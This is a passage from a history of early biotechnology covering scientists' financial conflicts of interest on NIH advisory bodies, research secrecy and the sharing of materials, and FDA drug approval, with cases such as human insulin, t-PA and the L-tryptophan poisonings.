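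Genentech raised its first money and signed its contract with Eli Lilly when the Patent Office still refused to patent bacteria and the Cohen–Boyer application was years from approval, so its early investors were betting mainly on whether the science would work. By the time it offered shares to the public, though, it was asking people to invest in drugs it had not yet sold, and the prospect of keeping competitors out for 17 years must have been part of the attraction. Patents probably did more for investment than for safety, since investors had their own money at stake and good reason to check what a company owned.

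## Scientists who held company shares while advising on risk

By 1980 several of the best-known molecular biologists in the United States owned shares in biotechnology companies that stood to gain from lighter safety rules. NIH and Congress still had to ask molecular biologists how dangerous the work was, because few other people understood it well enough to judge.

### What a shareholding changes

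A rule that delays a company's product or requires an expensive laboratory can lower the value of its shares, so a scientist who owns shares and advises on such a rule has a financial interest in what the government decides. A consultant's fee, by contrast, is usually the same whatever the decision.

Advice from a scientist who holds company shares may still be right. The financial interest matters most where the evidence leaves room for judgement, for example on how many experiments are enough, or whether a hazard nobody has observed should hold up the work. The 1976 Guidelines depended heavily on such judgements, and their drafters admitted that they were partly guessing.

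When advisers disclose that they own shares, listeners know to be careful, but the advisers still own the shares. Listeners also can't tell how much less to trust the advice, and they have no one better to ask if most other experts own shares too.

In *University/Industry Relationships*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1984) gave Congress arguments for and against disclosing professors' ties to companies. The public pays for university research, so it arguably has a right to know whether a professor who testifies about a harmful chemical also consults for its manufacturer. But disclosure might lead people to dismiss sound testimony through guilt by association, and an expert who knows both research and product development may have a more objective view. The argument against disclosure is a good reason to listen to company scientists but not to keep their shareholdings private, because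 an adviser who learns from working with a company still has a stake in the outcome.

University scientists without shares also wanted lighter rules, so that they could get on with their experiments. A professor who owned shares had both this reason and a financial one, and an observer could not easily separate the two.

### Professors with companies

Herbert Boyer already owned part of Genentech in early 1977, when he was asking NIH to approve pBR322, the plasmid from his university laboratory. The request was proper, since the people who had built the plasmid were the obvious ones to supply data on it. But Genentech's somatostatin experiments took place in the same laboratory that year, so a better plasmid could also help the company. *Biotechnology* (Johnson, 1981), a briefing for Congress updated until July 1982, lists him as a director and vice president of Genentech who was still a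 professor at the University of California, San Francisco.

Walter Gilbert of Harvard was a founder of Biogen. His views on the safety of recombinant DNA came up when the Supreme Court heard the Chakrabarty patent case in 1980. The Solicitor General, who was arguing against the patent, replied that Gilbert's involvement with a company made him "hardly an impartial observer" of the debate over hazards. The description was fair, but it came from a lawyer trying to win a case and didn't show that Gilbert was wrong about safety.

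Johnson gives other examples. Mark Ptashne, who worked in the same Harvard department as Gilbert, was part owner of a rival company, Genetics Institute. Winston Brill of the University of Wisconsin was associated with Cetus. James Watson was setting up a corporation to commercialise discoveries from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which he directed.

Harvard nearly became a shareholder in Ptashne's company. The university would have licensed its patents on his work to the company in return for royalties and a 10 percent share, without investing any money. President Derek Bok sent the faculty a discussion memorandum on 9 October 1980. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Ptashne Fiasco*, the university's lawyer had written nine single-spaced pages on "technology transfer" without naming Ptashne, which made some professors suspicious. Others resented what looked like special treatment for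 him. Otto Solbrig, a biologist on the Faculty Council, said the administrators "saw dollar signs and got excited".

Bok dropped the plan on 17 November. The Harvard Crimson's *Setbacks* reports that he feared mixing academic work with financial goals would compromise it. The faculty had asked whether professors would neglect their teaching, and how Harvard would choose between two professors who each wanted a company. These worries were reasonable, but they were about university life, and safety hardly came up. Yet Harvard's biosafety committee had to check its professors' work against the NIH Guidelines, and the plan would have given the university a stake in one of those professors' businesses.

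The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *No DNA deal* said the public could feel reassured by Harvard's decision to stay out of the business. But Ptashne started Genetics Institute anyway and kept his professorship, so the decision did not change his own financial interest.

### The proposal for a voluntary code

In April 1981 the RAC discussed a proposal by David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Allan Campbell of Stanford to turn the NIH Guidelines into a voluntary code of practice. According to Johnson's 1982 briefing on the Guidelines, the proposal would have lowered physical containment for most experiments, kept the list of prohibited experiments and abolished every penalty for breaking the rules. NIH could have asked its grantees to follow the Guidelines but could no longer have withdrawn their funding if they refused.

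If NIH had stopped enforcing the Guidelines, a company without NIH funding would have gained little directly, because the Guidelines had never bound it. It might have benefited indirectly, because a victim who sued it would have had a harder time relying on rules that NIH no longer enforced. The main beneficiaries would have been scientists at universities with NIH grants, including those whose laboratories also worked for companies.

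Johnson does not say whether Baltimore or Campbell had a stake in any company. A member of Congress who relied on her briefing could therefore have weighed their argument without knowing whether either man would profit from it. They could also have made the proposal for scientific reasons. Baltimore had helped to organise Asilomar, and LeRoy Walters writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that other organisers of the meeting also favoured a voluntary code or the abolition of the RAC. The organisers had asked for caution when they knew very little about the hazards. By 1981 they had the results of the Falmouth meeting and the polyoma experiments, which could have changed their minds whether or not they owned shares.

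The RAC sent the proposal to a working group, which met twice that summer. The group refused to make the Guidelines voluntary but suggested dropping the detailed rules on who sat on local biosafety committees. In September Baltimore offered a compromise, which the RAC amended and published for comment on 4 December. This version was looser than the original in one respect, because it removed the prohibitions altogether and only warned scientists against cloning toxin genes or giving organisms drug resistance they did not already have.

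Susan Gottesman's alternative, which kept the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, appeared three days later. The RAC voted 17–3 for her version in February 1982, and the acting director of NIH then accepted it.

The RAC put forward a voluntary code in December and rejected it two months later. Under a procedure adopted in 1978, NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the RAC met, and the RAC had to discuss the public's comments in open session. Those comments strongly favoured mandatory rules. This procedure probably did more than disclosure could have to limit the influence of scientists with a stake in the outcome, because it let people without shares or grants object before the vote.

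The vote is also some evidence that the RAC was not simply serving the industry. It is weaker evidence than 17 to 3 suggests, because both proposals loosened the rules and differed in how far they went. Johnson doesn't say how many of the twenty voters had company ties, so it is unclear from the result whether shareholders voted differently from everyone else.

### The case for using interested experts

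The best defence of the advisers is that few other experts were available. The National Academies found that even large corporations lacked the expertise and staff to enter the field, so they hired university researchers as consultants or paid for their research. Excluding everyone with ties to a company would have removed many of the people who knew most about cloning.

People other than the advisers also supplied evidence and had a say. The infectious-disease specialists who met at Falmouth had not built their careers on cloning, and their finding that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless also supported looser rules for it. The RAC included non-biologists by then, and Ray Thornton, a former congressman, chaired it in this period. Walters records that Thornton and Fredrickson both wanted to relax the rules further while keeping the committee.

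This is a good argument for hearing from experts with a financial stake, but not for letting them vote. A committee can take evidence from a company's founder and leave the decision to others. That would have been practical for many of the questions before the RAC, since a physician or an industrial safety specialist didn't need to know how to clone a gene to judge what happens when bacteria escape.

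### How common the ties were

Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of environmental policy at Tufts University, spent years counting the financial ties between academic scientists and companies. In a 1996 study of fourteen journals, he and his colleagues checked whether each article's first or last author was an academic with a financial interest in the research. In biology, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last usually runs the laboratory. According to The Scientist's *Studies Call Attention To Ethics Of Industry Support*, 34 percent of the articles had such an author, and almost none mentioned the interest.

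The study showed that these interests were common and that readers seldom heard of them, but not that they had biased anyone. To test for bias, researchers would need to compare the conclusions of scientists with and without an interest who had studied the same question, and to allow for the possibility that companies seek out scientists who already agree with them. A count made in the 1990s also can't show how many of NIH's advisers owned shares in 1981.

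*Nature* responded to the study with a February 1997 editorial that warned against "financial correctness" and defended the journal's policy of not requiring disclosure. Scientific American's *The Ties That Bind*, which discloses that the two magazines have the same owner, observes that without proof of wrongdoing, the case for disclosure rests largely on how the public sees science. But undisclosed interests make wrongdoing harder to prove, because outsiders don't know which papers to check.

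According to the consulting firm Arthur D. Little (1990), in at least one documented case of harm, two scientists at the Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary, a Harvard teaching hospital, reported misleading test results while each held significant equity in a company set up to sell the product being tested. One case can't show how often this happens or prove that the shares were the cause.

Studies of company-funded scientists found less to worry about, but they did not test whether shareholders gave slanted advice on risk. David Blumenthal of Massachusetts General Hospital found that professors with corporate funding published more papers than their colleagues, up to a point. In interviews for the Office of Technology Assessment, nearly 85 percent of respondents thought that company ties had not changed how university scientists did their research. The sample was small and unrepresentative,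 and many of the respondents were in effect judging themselves and their colleagues.

People who study conflicts of interest may have commitments of their own. *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2018) examined a National Academies committee on genetically engineered crops. Tim Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group critical of those crops. The paper lists his affiliation, so readers could take it into account.

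### Hearings, university rules and federal rules

On 8 and 9 June 1981, a House subcommittee held hearings on the commercialisation of university biology. Its chairman, Albert Gore, asked whether industry was "skimming off the cream produced by decades of taxpayer funded work". He was mainly concerned with who profited from public research, and advice on risk was at most a side issue. The subcommittee later asked the National Academy of Sciences and the Association of American Universities to draft a code of ethics for deals between universities and companies.

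In March 1982 the heads of Stanford, Harvard, MIT, the California Institute of Technology and the University of California met scientists and business leaders at Pajaro Dunes, near Watsonville, California, and produced a ten-page statement of recommendations for universities. Everyone at the meeting had something to gain from deals between universities and companies, and the public had no comparable representative. Two of the universities shared the income from the Cohen–Boyer patents.

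Universities were also writing their own rules. In September 1981 Harvard's faculty council proposed that professors report outside commitments to a new committee and spend no more than 20 percent of their time on them. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most universities enforced their consulting rules through an honour system, so professors judged their own compliance.

Some universities went further and made scientists give up either a company interest or the work that conflicted with it. Raymond Valentine, a plant geneticist at the University of California, Davis, helped negotiate a $2.5 million research grant from Allied Chemical while he was founding a company, Calgene. Allied then bought 20 percent of Calgene, and Valentine agreed to stop working on the grant. Bjorn Olsen of Harvard told The Harvard Crimson (*Conflicting Connections*, 1995) that he had to choose between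 his stock options in the company Organogenesis and its support for his research. He gave up the options. Such rules remove conflicts that disclosure would only reveal, but they can also lead scientists to leave. Gilbert announced that he would resign from Harvard in July 1982 rather than give up his position at Biogen.

In 1995, federal rules began requiring scientists with grants from NIH or other parts of the Public Health Service to tell their universities about related shareholdings worth more than $10,000 or more than 5 percent of a company. The university then had to manage, reduce or eliminate any conflict it found. After Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a University of Pennsylvania gene-therapy trial in 1999, Fredrickson predicted stricter rules on researchers' financial involvement in their own studies.

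The Public Health Service tightened its rules in 2011. Scientists must disclose shares in a publicly traded company and recent payments from it if together they exceed $5,000. They must disclose any shares in a private company. The distinction is sensible because a founder's shares in a new company may have no market price and still make her rich later. If the university decides that the shares create a conflict with the funded research, it must write a plan to manage the conflict and make the basic facts available to the public. The plan can require the scientist to sell the shares, but the rules don't forbid owning them.

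A separate law bars scientists on federal advisory committees like the RAC from taking part in particular matters that affect their own finances. Officials can waive the bar when the need for a member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict.

The Public Health Service rules, like the NIH Guidelines, are a condition of funding. They cover a professor with an NIH grant who owns part of a company, but not the company's scientists if their research has no federal funding.

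## What commercialization did to the sharing of results and materials

A scientist who owns part of a company has a reason to keep her results from its competitors. Boyer's laboratory had given its plasmids freely to other scientists, and critics feared that company money would end this kind of sharing. Academic biologists did become more guarded between the 1960s and the 1990s, but rivalry between scientists seems to explain the change at least as much as money does.

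### Four kinds of withholding

People often use "secrecy" to mean several things. A scientist may delay publication, for example until a lawyer has filed a patent application. Everyone eventually gets the result, though some may have wasted months repeating the work. She may publish but refuse to share the data, so nobody can check her analysis. She may refuse to share materials, such as a cell line or a genetically altered mouse, which another laboratory may be unable to make. Or she may keep a result as a trade secret and never publish it, so outsiders don't know to ask for it.

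Patents work differently, because the owner has to publish the invention. Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, point out that a patent gives its owner a legal right to exclude other researchers but often no practical way to do it. (Wesley Cohen is not the Stanley Cohen of the cloning patents.) The owner would have to discover that a laboratory was using the invention and then pay for a lawsuit over a small experiment. By contrast, the owner of a laboratory mouse can withhold it by not answering a request.

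Companies had a stronger reason than universities to keep materials to themselves. According to *University/Industry Relationships*, they often treated research materials as trade secrets because developing a product was risky and expensive, and a new drug could cost $50 million or more.

### What scientists reported

Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues surveyed more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 major American universities for *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* (1986). Biotechnology researchers with industry money were much more likely than their colleagues to say that their work had produced trade secrets. Maia Harris gives the figures as 12 percent and 3 percent in a Harvard Crimson news story, *Industry Funds Sway Researchers' Aims, Says Harvard Study*, though she describes the behaviour more loosely as keeping results secret. Blumenthal and his colleagues warned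 that they had not shown that the money caused this, and companies may well have picked scientists who already had commercial interests.

A companion survey, *Industrial support of university research in biotechnology* (1986), asked companies similar questions and suggested that the risks to openness might be greater with small firms. Pink Sheet's *Industry/Academia Biotechnology Research Accounted for 23% of Patents* reports that 106 companies took part. Of those that supported university research, 41 percent had obtained at least one trade secret from it. This is compatible with the much lower figure for professors, since a company that paid for ten projects was counted even if only one produced a trade secret.

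Delay was more common than permanent secrecy. Blumenthal (1997) and his colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 life scientists and found that almost 20 percent had delayed a publication by more than six months in the previous three years, most often because of patents and nearly as often to protect a scientific lead. Krimsky (2018) points out that 28 percent of the 410 scientists who had delayed did so to slow the spread of results they didn't want. That is about 115 people, or between 5 and 6 percent of everyone surveyed. This may be the most important figure here for safety, because evidence of a hazard is an obvious example of an unwanted result. But the survey didn't establish how many of the results concerned safety.

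Only 9 percent of the scientists in that survey admitted to having refused to share results or materials. Refusals looked more common when researchers asked the people making the requests. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the hundred universities with the most NIH funding. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 47 percent of the geneticists who had asked other academics for data, materials or information about published work had been refused at least once in three years.

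That figure counts scientists who were refused at least once. Only about 10 percent of all requests failed, but if each request has a one in ten chance of failing, a scientist who makes six has a 47 percent chance of at least one refusal. Withholding still had serious consequences. It had kept 28 percent of the geneticists from confirming published research and led 21 percent to abandon a promising line of work.

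John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen asked 414 biomedical researchers at universities, government laboratories and non-profit institutes how patents and access to materials had affected their work in 2003 and 2004. Patents had delayed about 1 percent of them and led none to abandon a project, and only 5 percent regularly checked whether a patent covered their work. Access to materials was a much bigger problem. Nineteen percent said that their most recent request for materials had failed, and Cohen and Walsh report that one in nine had to abandon a project each year because a request for materials or information went unanswered. Whether the owner had patented the material made no difference. To protect the commercial value of their results, 7 percent had delayed a publication by more than a month and 4 percent had decided not to publish something at all.

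Among genomics researchers, the refusal rate in this survey was 18 percent, compared with the 10 percent that Campbell's group found for the late 1990s. The increase may be real, but the two groups asked their questions differently. When researchers repeated Campbell's survey in 2013, the share of scientists who had been refused had not changed significantly.

### Money or rivalry

None of these surveys goes back before 1976, so they can't show that scientists shared more freely before biotechnology companies existed. The best earlier evidence comes from the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who in 1966 asked American academic scientists how safe they felt discussing their current research with others doing similar work. Hong and Walsh (2008), in *For Money or Glory?*, compared the scientists' answers with answers to a nearly identical question asked in 1998.

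| Field | Did not feel safe with everyone, 1966 | Did not feel safe with everyone, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 55% | 87% |
| Physics | 48% | 64% |
| Mathematics | 45% | 55% |

Ten years before Genentech was founded, more than half of experimental biologists were already holding something back from a rival. The later rise was large, and largest in the field with the most commercial activity, which fits the critics' account. But mathematicians and physicists also became more guarded, and few of them did work that a drug company would buy. Only 89 biologists answered the question in 1998, the two samples were selected differently, and two surveys 32 years apart can't show whether the change began before the companies did. The surveys also measured only reluctance to talk about unfinished work. Nobody seems to have counted refusals to share data or materials before 1976, so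 there is no baseline for the kinds of withholding that later surveys found most damaging.

In the 1998 survey, scientists' worry that someone would beat them to a result was the strongest predictor of secrecy, and the share of biologists with this worry had risen from 63 to 81 percent. Applying for patents had no detectable effect on biologists' secrecy. Scientists with industry funding were more secretive, although this result was no longer statistically significant once Hong and Walsh estimated missing answers. Scientists who worked with company researchers seemed, if anything, more open. Hong and Walsh suggest that a company that only provides funding may be treating the laboratory as a subcontractor, while one that collaborates wants access to the whole field's expertise and accepts some openness to get it.

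Scientists' own explanations also point to rivalry. In American Scientist's *Sharing in Science*, 75 percent of geneticists who withheld results before publication said they were protecting their students' ability to publish, and 67 percent said they were protecting their own. Only 21 percent mentioned agreements with industry. People probably understate commercial motives, which look worse in a university than concern for a student. The surveys of refusals partly avoid this problem because researchers also looked at who refused. Scientists with commercial activities refused more often, even after the researchers adjusted for competition.

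The trend in company funding is some further evidence for rivalry as a cause of withholding. Zinner, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues found in *Participation of Academic Scientists in Relationships with Industry* that by 2007 industry was supporting significantly less university research than in 1985 or 1995. If company grants had been the main cause, withholding should have become less common as they declined, but there is no sign that it did. However, more than half of the scientists still had some tie to industry, and shares or a consulting contract could have the same effect as a grant.

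Money and rivalry are also hard to separate in principle. A biologist who comes first may win a professorship, more grants and an offer from a company, each of which intensifies the race. The rivals in the insulin race of 1977 wanted scientific credit and had companies waiting for the result. The Scientist's *Tying Up Science* quotes Walsh blaming "a combination of scientific competition, wanting to publish first, and commercial interests more broadly". This seems right for universities, where commercial interests worsened an old habit of not sharing.

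### Looking for cause

Economists have studied how restrictions affect later research by looking for cases where access to a discovery changed but the discovery stayed the same.

In *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, Murray and Stern (2005) studied 169 discoveries that scientists had both published and patented. The paper usually comes out well before the Patent Office grants the patent, so they could compare citations to the same paper before and after the grant. Because citations to any paper rise and fall with age, they used unpatented papers from the same journal to estimate how many citations each paper would have received without the grant. They found that citations after the grant were 9 to 17 percent lower than expected.

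*Of Mice and Academics* (2016), by Murray, Philippe Aghion and others, covers a case in which restrictions were loosened. The chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to a mouse engineered to develop cancer and to Cre-lox, a method of deleting chosen genes in mice. It wanted far-reaching rights over whatever researchers developed with them, and many academics refused its terms. In the late 1990s NIH negotiated easier terms for academic scientists. Research building on the affected mice then increased relative to research on engineered mice that the agreements did not cover. Much of the increase came from people trying new lines of work.

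Heidi Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), studied Celera, a company that raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to read human DNA. Celera charged companies for its sequences and used contracts to stop buyers from passing them on. These restrictions lasted at most two years for any gene, ending when the public project read the same gene and released the sequence. Williams compared genes that Celera had read first with genes that had been public from the start, and followed Celera's genes before and after their release. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and the development of products such as diagnostic tests by 20 to 30 percent, and work on those genes did not fully catch up once they were public.

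Patents on genes last far longer, but Bhaven Sampat and Williams found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019) that on average they had no important effect on follow-on innovation. Simply comparing patented genes with other genes would have been misleading, because patented genes had attracted more research even before anyone patented them. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in applications that failed. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so whether an applicant got a patent depended partly on luck.

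Cohen and Walsh's distinction between legal and practical exclusion explains most of this pattern. Celera controlled the data, and DuPont's terms covered mice that laboratories had to get from a supplier or another laboratory. But a scientist who wanted to study a patented gene could usually look up its sequence in a public database and start work without knowing about the patent.

Murray and Stern's result is harder to reconcile with the other findings, because they found that citations declined after the grant of a patent alone. The discoveries they studied may have been closer to commercial use, where patent owners pay more attention, or the patents may have come with restrictions on materials that don't show up in citation counts. Papers that report patentable discoveries may also attract a burst of early interest and then fade faster than others in the same journal. Sampat and Williams'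 comparison is less open to that objection because it included only patent applicants.

### What companies published

Genentech published a lot for a company with secrets to protect. Boyer had pressed for publication from the start, and the company usually filed for a patent before sending a paper to a journal. The somatostatin experiment appeared in *Science* in 1977, and the work on insulin and growth hormone in journals in 1979.

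Genentech gave up some secrecy under this policy, but the policy helped it hire young scientists who still wanted an academic reputation. It also gave investors and drug companies better evidence that the methods worked than a press release would have. Once the company had filed for a patent, it had less to lose by describing the invention.

The papers also contained much of what a safety reviewer would want to know about the original organism, including the host, the plasmid and the inserted gene, but much less about manufacturing. Companies grew improved strains in their production tanks, and the risk also depended on the volume, waste treatment, spills and the workers' health. Companies had commercial reasons to keep some of this information private and no scientific reason to publish the rest.

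A reviewer can assess such facts in confidence without the company publishing them. NIH reviewed company submissions confidentially in closed session, but it could not make a company hand over anything. Even full disclosure to NIH would not have let outside scientists test the claims. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin could test the polyoma virus in *E. coli* because they made the recombinant bacteria themselves. To test whether a company's insulin-producing strain survived in sewage, a scientist would have needed the strain itself, which the company could have refused to send.

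Funders could address this kind of refusal at universities. In 1999 NIH issued guidelines encouraging its grantees to share materials made with federal money. Since 2000, federal funders and many journals have adopted policies requiring more open sharing of data and materials after publication. By 2013 academic life scientists were sending each other fewer requests and getting much of what they needed from public repositories. A company that paid for its own research and chose not to publish could still withhold its data and strains.

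## Drug approval as the binding check on what firms could sell

A company that wanted to sell a medicine in the United States could keep its data and strains from NIH and other scientists, but not from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's authority depends on a product's intended use, regardless of who paid to develop it. The first recombinant DNA products were hormones for patients, so Genentech and its rivals had to satisfy a regulator decades older than their industry.

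### Where the FDA's power came from

Congress gave the FDA most of its power over drugs after disasters. Stepp (1999), in *The History of FDA Regulation of Biotechnology in the Twentieth Century*, describes how a 1906 law let the agency seize impure or falsely labelled drugs, but only once they were on sale. In 1937 a company dissolved the drug sulfanilamide in a poisonous solvent, and more than 70 people died. Simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, but the law didn't require any. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which strictly meant a preparation made with alcohol.

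In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But the FDA could not consider whether the drug worked, and if it failed to act within a fixed period of at most 180 days, the company could start selling. Congress corrected both weaknesses in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Since then a company has had to show that its drug works and wait for the FDA's approval, however long that takes.

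The FDA can also enforce its rules in ways that NIH never could. Its inspectors may enter a drug factory without giving a reason, take samples and seize products. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1943, courts have been able to convict a responsible executive of a violation even if he didn't intend it.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Drug development starts with tests on cells and animals, which the company pays for and either runs or commissions. The company doesn't need the FDA's permission for this work, but it needs the results to convince the FDA that the drug is safe enough to try in people.

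The company then files an investigational new drug application. According to the National Academies, in the mid-1980s this contained the drug's composition, how the company made it, the animal results, the plan for the human trials, the consent forms and the investigators' backgrounds. The company has to supply the evidence, but the trials can begin after 30 days unless the FDA has found the evidence inadequate and objected.

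Human trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to look for harmful effects and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see if it seems to work. Phase 3 may involve thousands of patients, normally assigned at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. The company must justify continuing at each phase, and the FDA can stop a trial it considers too dangerous.

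If the results are good, the company applies to sell the drug. It submits the trial results and a full description of its manufacturing methods, and FDA inspectors check that the factory can make the same product reliably. Vaccines, blood products and similar medicines, called biologics, need a licence instead of a drug approval, and the FDA may also test them batch by batch. The burden of proof at this stage is entirely on the company, so the product stays off the market if the evidence is inadequate or the FDA hasn't finished its review. Proposals for premarket approval of AI models are based on this rule.

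Once the drug is on sale, the company must report injuries and get approval for important changes in manufacturing. But the drug now stays on the market unless the FDA finds grounds to withdraw it, so delay benefits the company.

A manufacturer copying an existing drug could sometimes use a shorter approval procedure, but the FDA refused to allow this for recombinant products, even ones identical to a drug it had already approved. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, each legally counted as a "new drug" because experts did not yet generally recognise drugs made this way as safe and effective. The FDA also had a practical reason, because *E. coli* produces endotoxins, which could contaminate the product, and an engineered strain might change genetically during production.

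### Human insulin

Eli Lilly took Genentech's human insulin through the approval process. In the summer of 1980, researchers at Guy's Hospital in London gave it to 17 healthy men and found that it lowered blood sugar about as well as purified pig insulin. Lilly applied to sell it in May 1982, and the FDA approved it in October.

Regulators approved human insulin about four years after bacteria first made it. The National Academies estimated that a new drug usually took six to eight years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Insulin was an unusually easy case because doctors had sixty years of experience with the animal version, and a blood test could show within hours whether the new one worked. The main uncertainty was whether traces of the bacteria would harm patients who injected it every day for life. Lilly also knew the approval procedure, having sold insulin since 1923.

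To win approval, Lilly had to show that human insulin was safe and effective, but not that it was better than pig insulin, which already worked well for most diabetics.

### The t-PA decision

Genentech planned to sell its next major drug itself. The drug, tissue plasminogen activator (t-PA), is a human protein that dissolves blood clots. Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart muscle, so a drug that cleared the artery quickly might save some of that muscle.

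Genentech presented its evidence on Friday 29 May 1987 to an FDA advisory panel, a group of outside specialists whose recommendations the agency usually follows but doesn't have to. The company expected a favorable recommendation. The Los Angeles Times' *Rejection of Genentech’s Heart Drug Surprises Biotechnology Investors* (1987) reports that Genentech had scheduled a champagne reception, and that about 400 other executives and analysts had packed the auditorium. After five hours of presentations and questions, the panel declined to recommend approval and asked for further study.

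Genentech had shown that t-PA dissolved clots, but not that patients lived longer. The drug could also cause bleeding in the brain, so it might clear arteries and still kill as many people as it saved. An Italian trial of nearly 12,000 patients had already shown that streptokinase, an older and cheaper clot-dissolving drug, reduced deaths. In *Genentech's TPA Faced Tougher Test Before FDA*, Bennett also blames false assumptions, a lack of guidelines and a handoff within the FDA. If nobody had told Genentech clearly what evidence it needed, the agency was partly responsible for the company's surprise.

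Genentech's share price was $57.75 when the Los Angeles Times' *FDA May Delay Debut of Genentech Medicine* reported, before the meeting, that the panel would review the drug. The panel's decision cut the price by more than $11, or about a quarter, to $34, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech gene-splicers, drugmakers struggle to go commercial*. The price soon recovered to about $43, which was still 438 times the company's earnings per share, so investors were paying almost entirely for profits they hoped to see later.

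Genentech supplied more data quickly. Pink Sheet's *TPA Decision by FDA Is Close, FDA Com. Young Indicates* reports that by mid-July, the FDA's commissioner was saying on television that the agency had most of what it needed. The FDA approved t-PA on 13 November, 24 weeks after the panel met. The new evidence included signs that patients' hearts pumped better after treatment, and the agency didn't wait for a large survival trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Genentech Calls Approval by FDA of Heart Drug Biotech 'Endorsement'* reports a price of up to $2,500 a dose and analysts' forecasts of $500 million to $1 billion in annual sales.

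The forecasts were far too high. Genentech had spent $200 million developing t-PA and made much more of it than hospitals bought, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genentech Stops TPA Production Until ’89*. Its shares fell from a high of $51.25 to $16.125, a much larger drop than the panel had caused. Part of the decline came after unconfirmed reports, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Investors Rush to Sell Genentech Stock*, that a 5,000-patient trial run from Nottingham, England, had found that t-PA saved fewer lives than expected.

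The Nottingham researchers' results, published in 1988, showed that t-PA did save lives. About 7.2 percent of patients who received it died within a month, compared with 9.8 percent of those given a placebo. Its advantage over streptokinase was smaller. A 1993 trial of some 41,000 patients found about one fewer death per hundred with t-PA than with streptokinase, and the Los Angeles Times' *Genentech Stock Falls After Journal Questions Drug's Value* notes that streptokinase cost about a tenth as much.

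Some people probably died because of the delay in 1987, though fewer than a comparison with no treatment suggests, since doctors could already use streptokinase. The panel could not have known this. It asked the right question about a drug with a dangerous side effect, and without the panel's pressure Genentech would have had less reason to answer it.

### Paying for one trial at a time

Thomas Perkins had limited his first investment in Genentech to the experiment that would resolve its biggest risk. Drug trials let later investors do the same at each phase. Every phase ends with a result that outsiders can judge, and the company can't lower the standard because the FDA sets it. Investors can pay for phase 1 and wait for the results before paying for phase 2. Larger drug companies often make similar deals with small ones, with payments due when a trial starts or the FDA approves the drug.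 These deals resemble Lilly's benchmarks for Genentech, except that the later payments depend on results in patients instead of milligrams of protein.

*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (an industry association) and two data companies, gives success rates for 2011 to 2020. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, estimated the average cost of each phase in 2013 dollars. The table combines these figures for 100 drugs entering phase 1. The totals are rough because the two studies covered different drugs.

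| Stage | Drugs entering | Share that advance | Average cost per drug | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 100 | 52% | $25 million | $2.5 billion |
| Phase 2 | 52 | 29% | $59 million | $3.1 billion |
| Phase 3 | 15 | 58% | $255 million | $3.8 billion |
| FDA review | 9 | 91% | Not included | Not included |

About eight of the hundred drugs reach the market. If investors had to pay for all three phases of every drug in advance, the trials would cost $33.9 billion. By stopping a drug's trials when it fails, they spend $9.4 billion, or roughly $1.2 billion for each approved drug. Most of the saving comes from the 85 drugs that never enter phase 3.

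The full cost of a new drug is disputed. DiMasi and his colleagues put it at $2.6 billion, including laboratory work, failures and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. They used confidential figures from ten companies, which outsiders can't check. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public records and got a median of around $1 billion, but found spending data for only 63 of the 355 drugs approved in the years they studied. By either estimate, a company needs far more money than Perkins first put into Genentech, and its drug will probably fail.

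The approval requirement gave investors a strong financial reason to care about harm to patients, since a dangerous drug would not be approved and they would lose their money. They had no comparable reason to care whether the laboratory had followed the NIH Guidelines.

### The L-tryptophan poisonings

L-tryptophan is an amino acid found in ordinary food. In the 1980s many Americans took it in pills for insomnia, depression or premenstrual symptoms. They used it much like a drug, but shops sold it as a dietary supplement, and its makers had not gone through drug approval. The FDA had less control over foods than over drugs. Stepp explains that since 1958 companies have needed approval for food additives that experts don't generally recognise as safe, but not for foods as a whole. In practice the FDA had not kept tryptophan pills off the market.

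In October 1989 doctors in New Mexico saw three women with severe muscle pain and very high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. All three had been taking L-tryptophan pills. In November the FDA warned the public and asked companies to recall the pills. Doctors named the illness eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. The Centers for Disease Control eventually counted about 1,500 cases and at least 37 deaths.

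Investigators traced most of the suspect pills to one Japanese manufacturer, Showa Denko, which grew engineered bacteria to make tryptophan. In Minnesota, Belongia and colleagues (1990) found that 29 of 30 patients had taken tryptophan from that company, compared with 21 of 35 users who hadn't become ill. This is strong evidence of a fault in Showa Denko's product, because a general danger from tryptophan should have affected other manufacturers' customers too.

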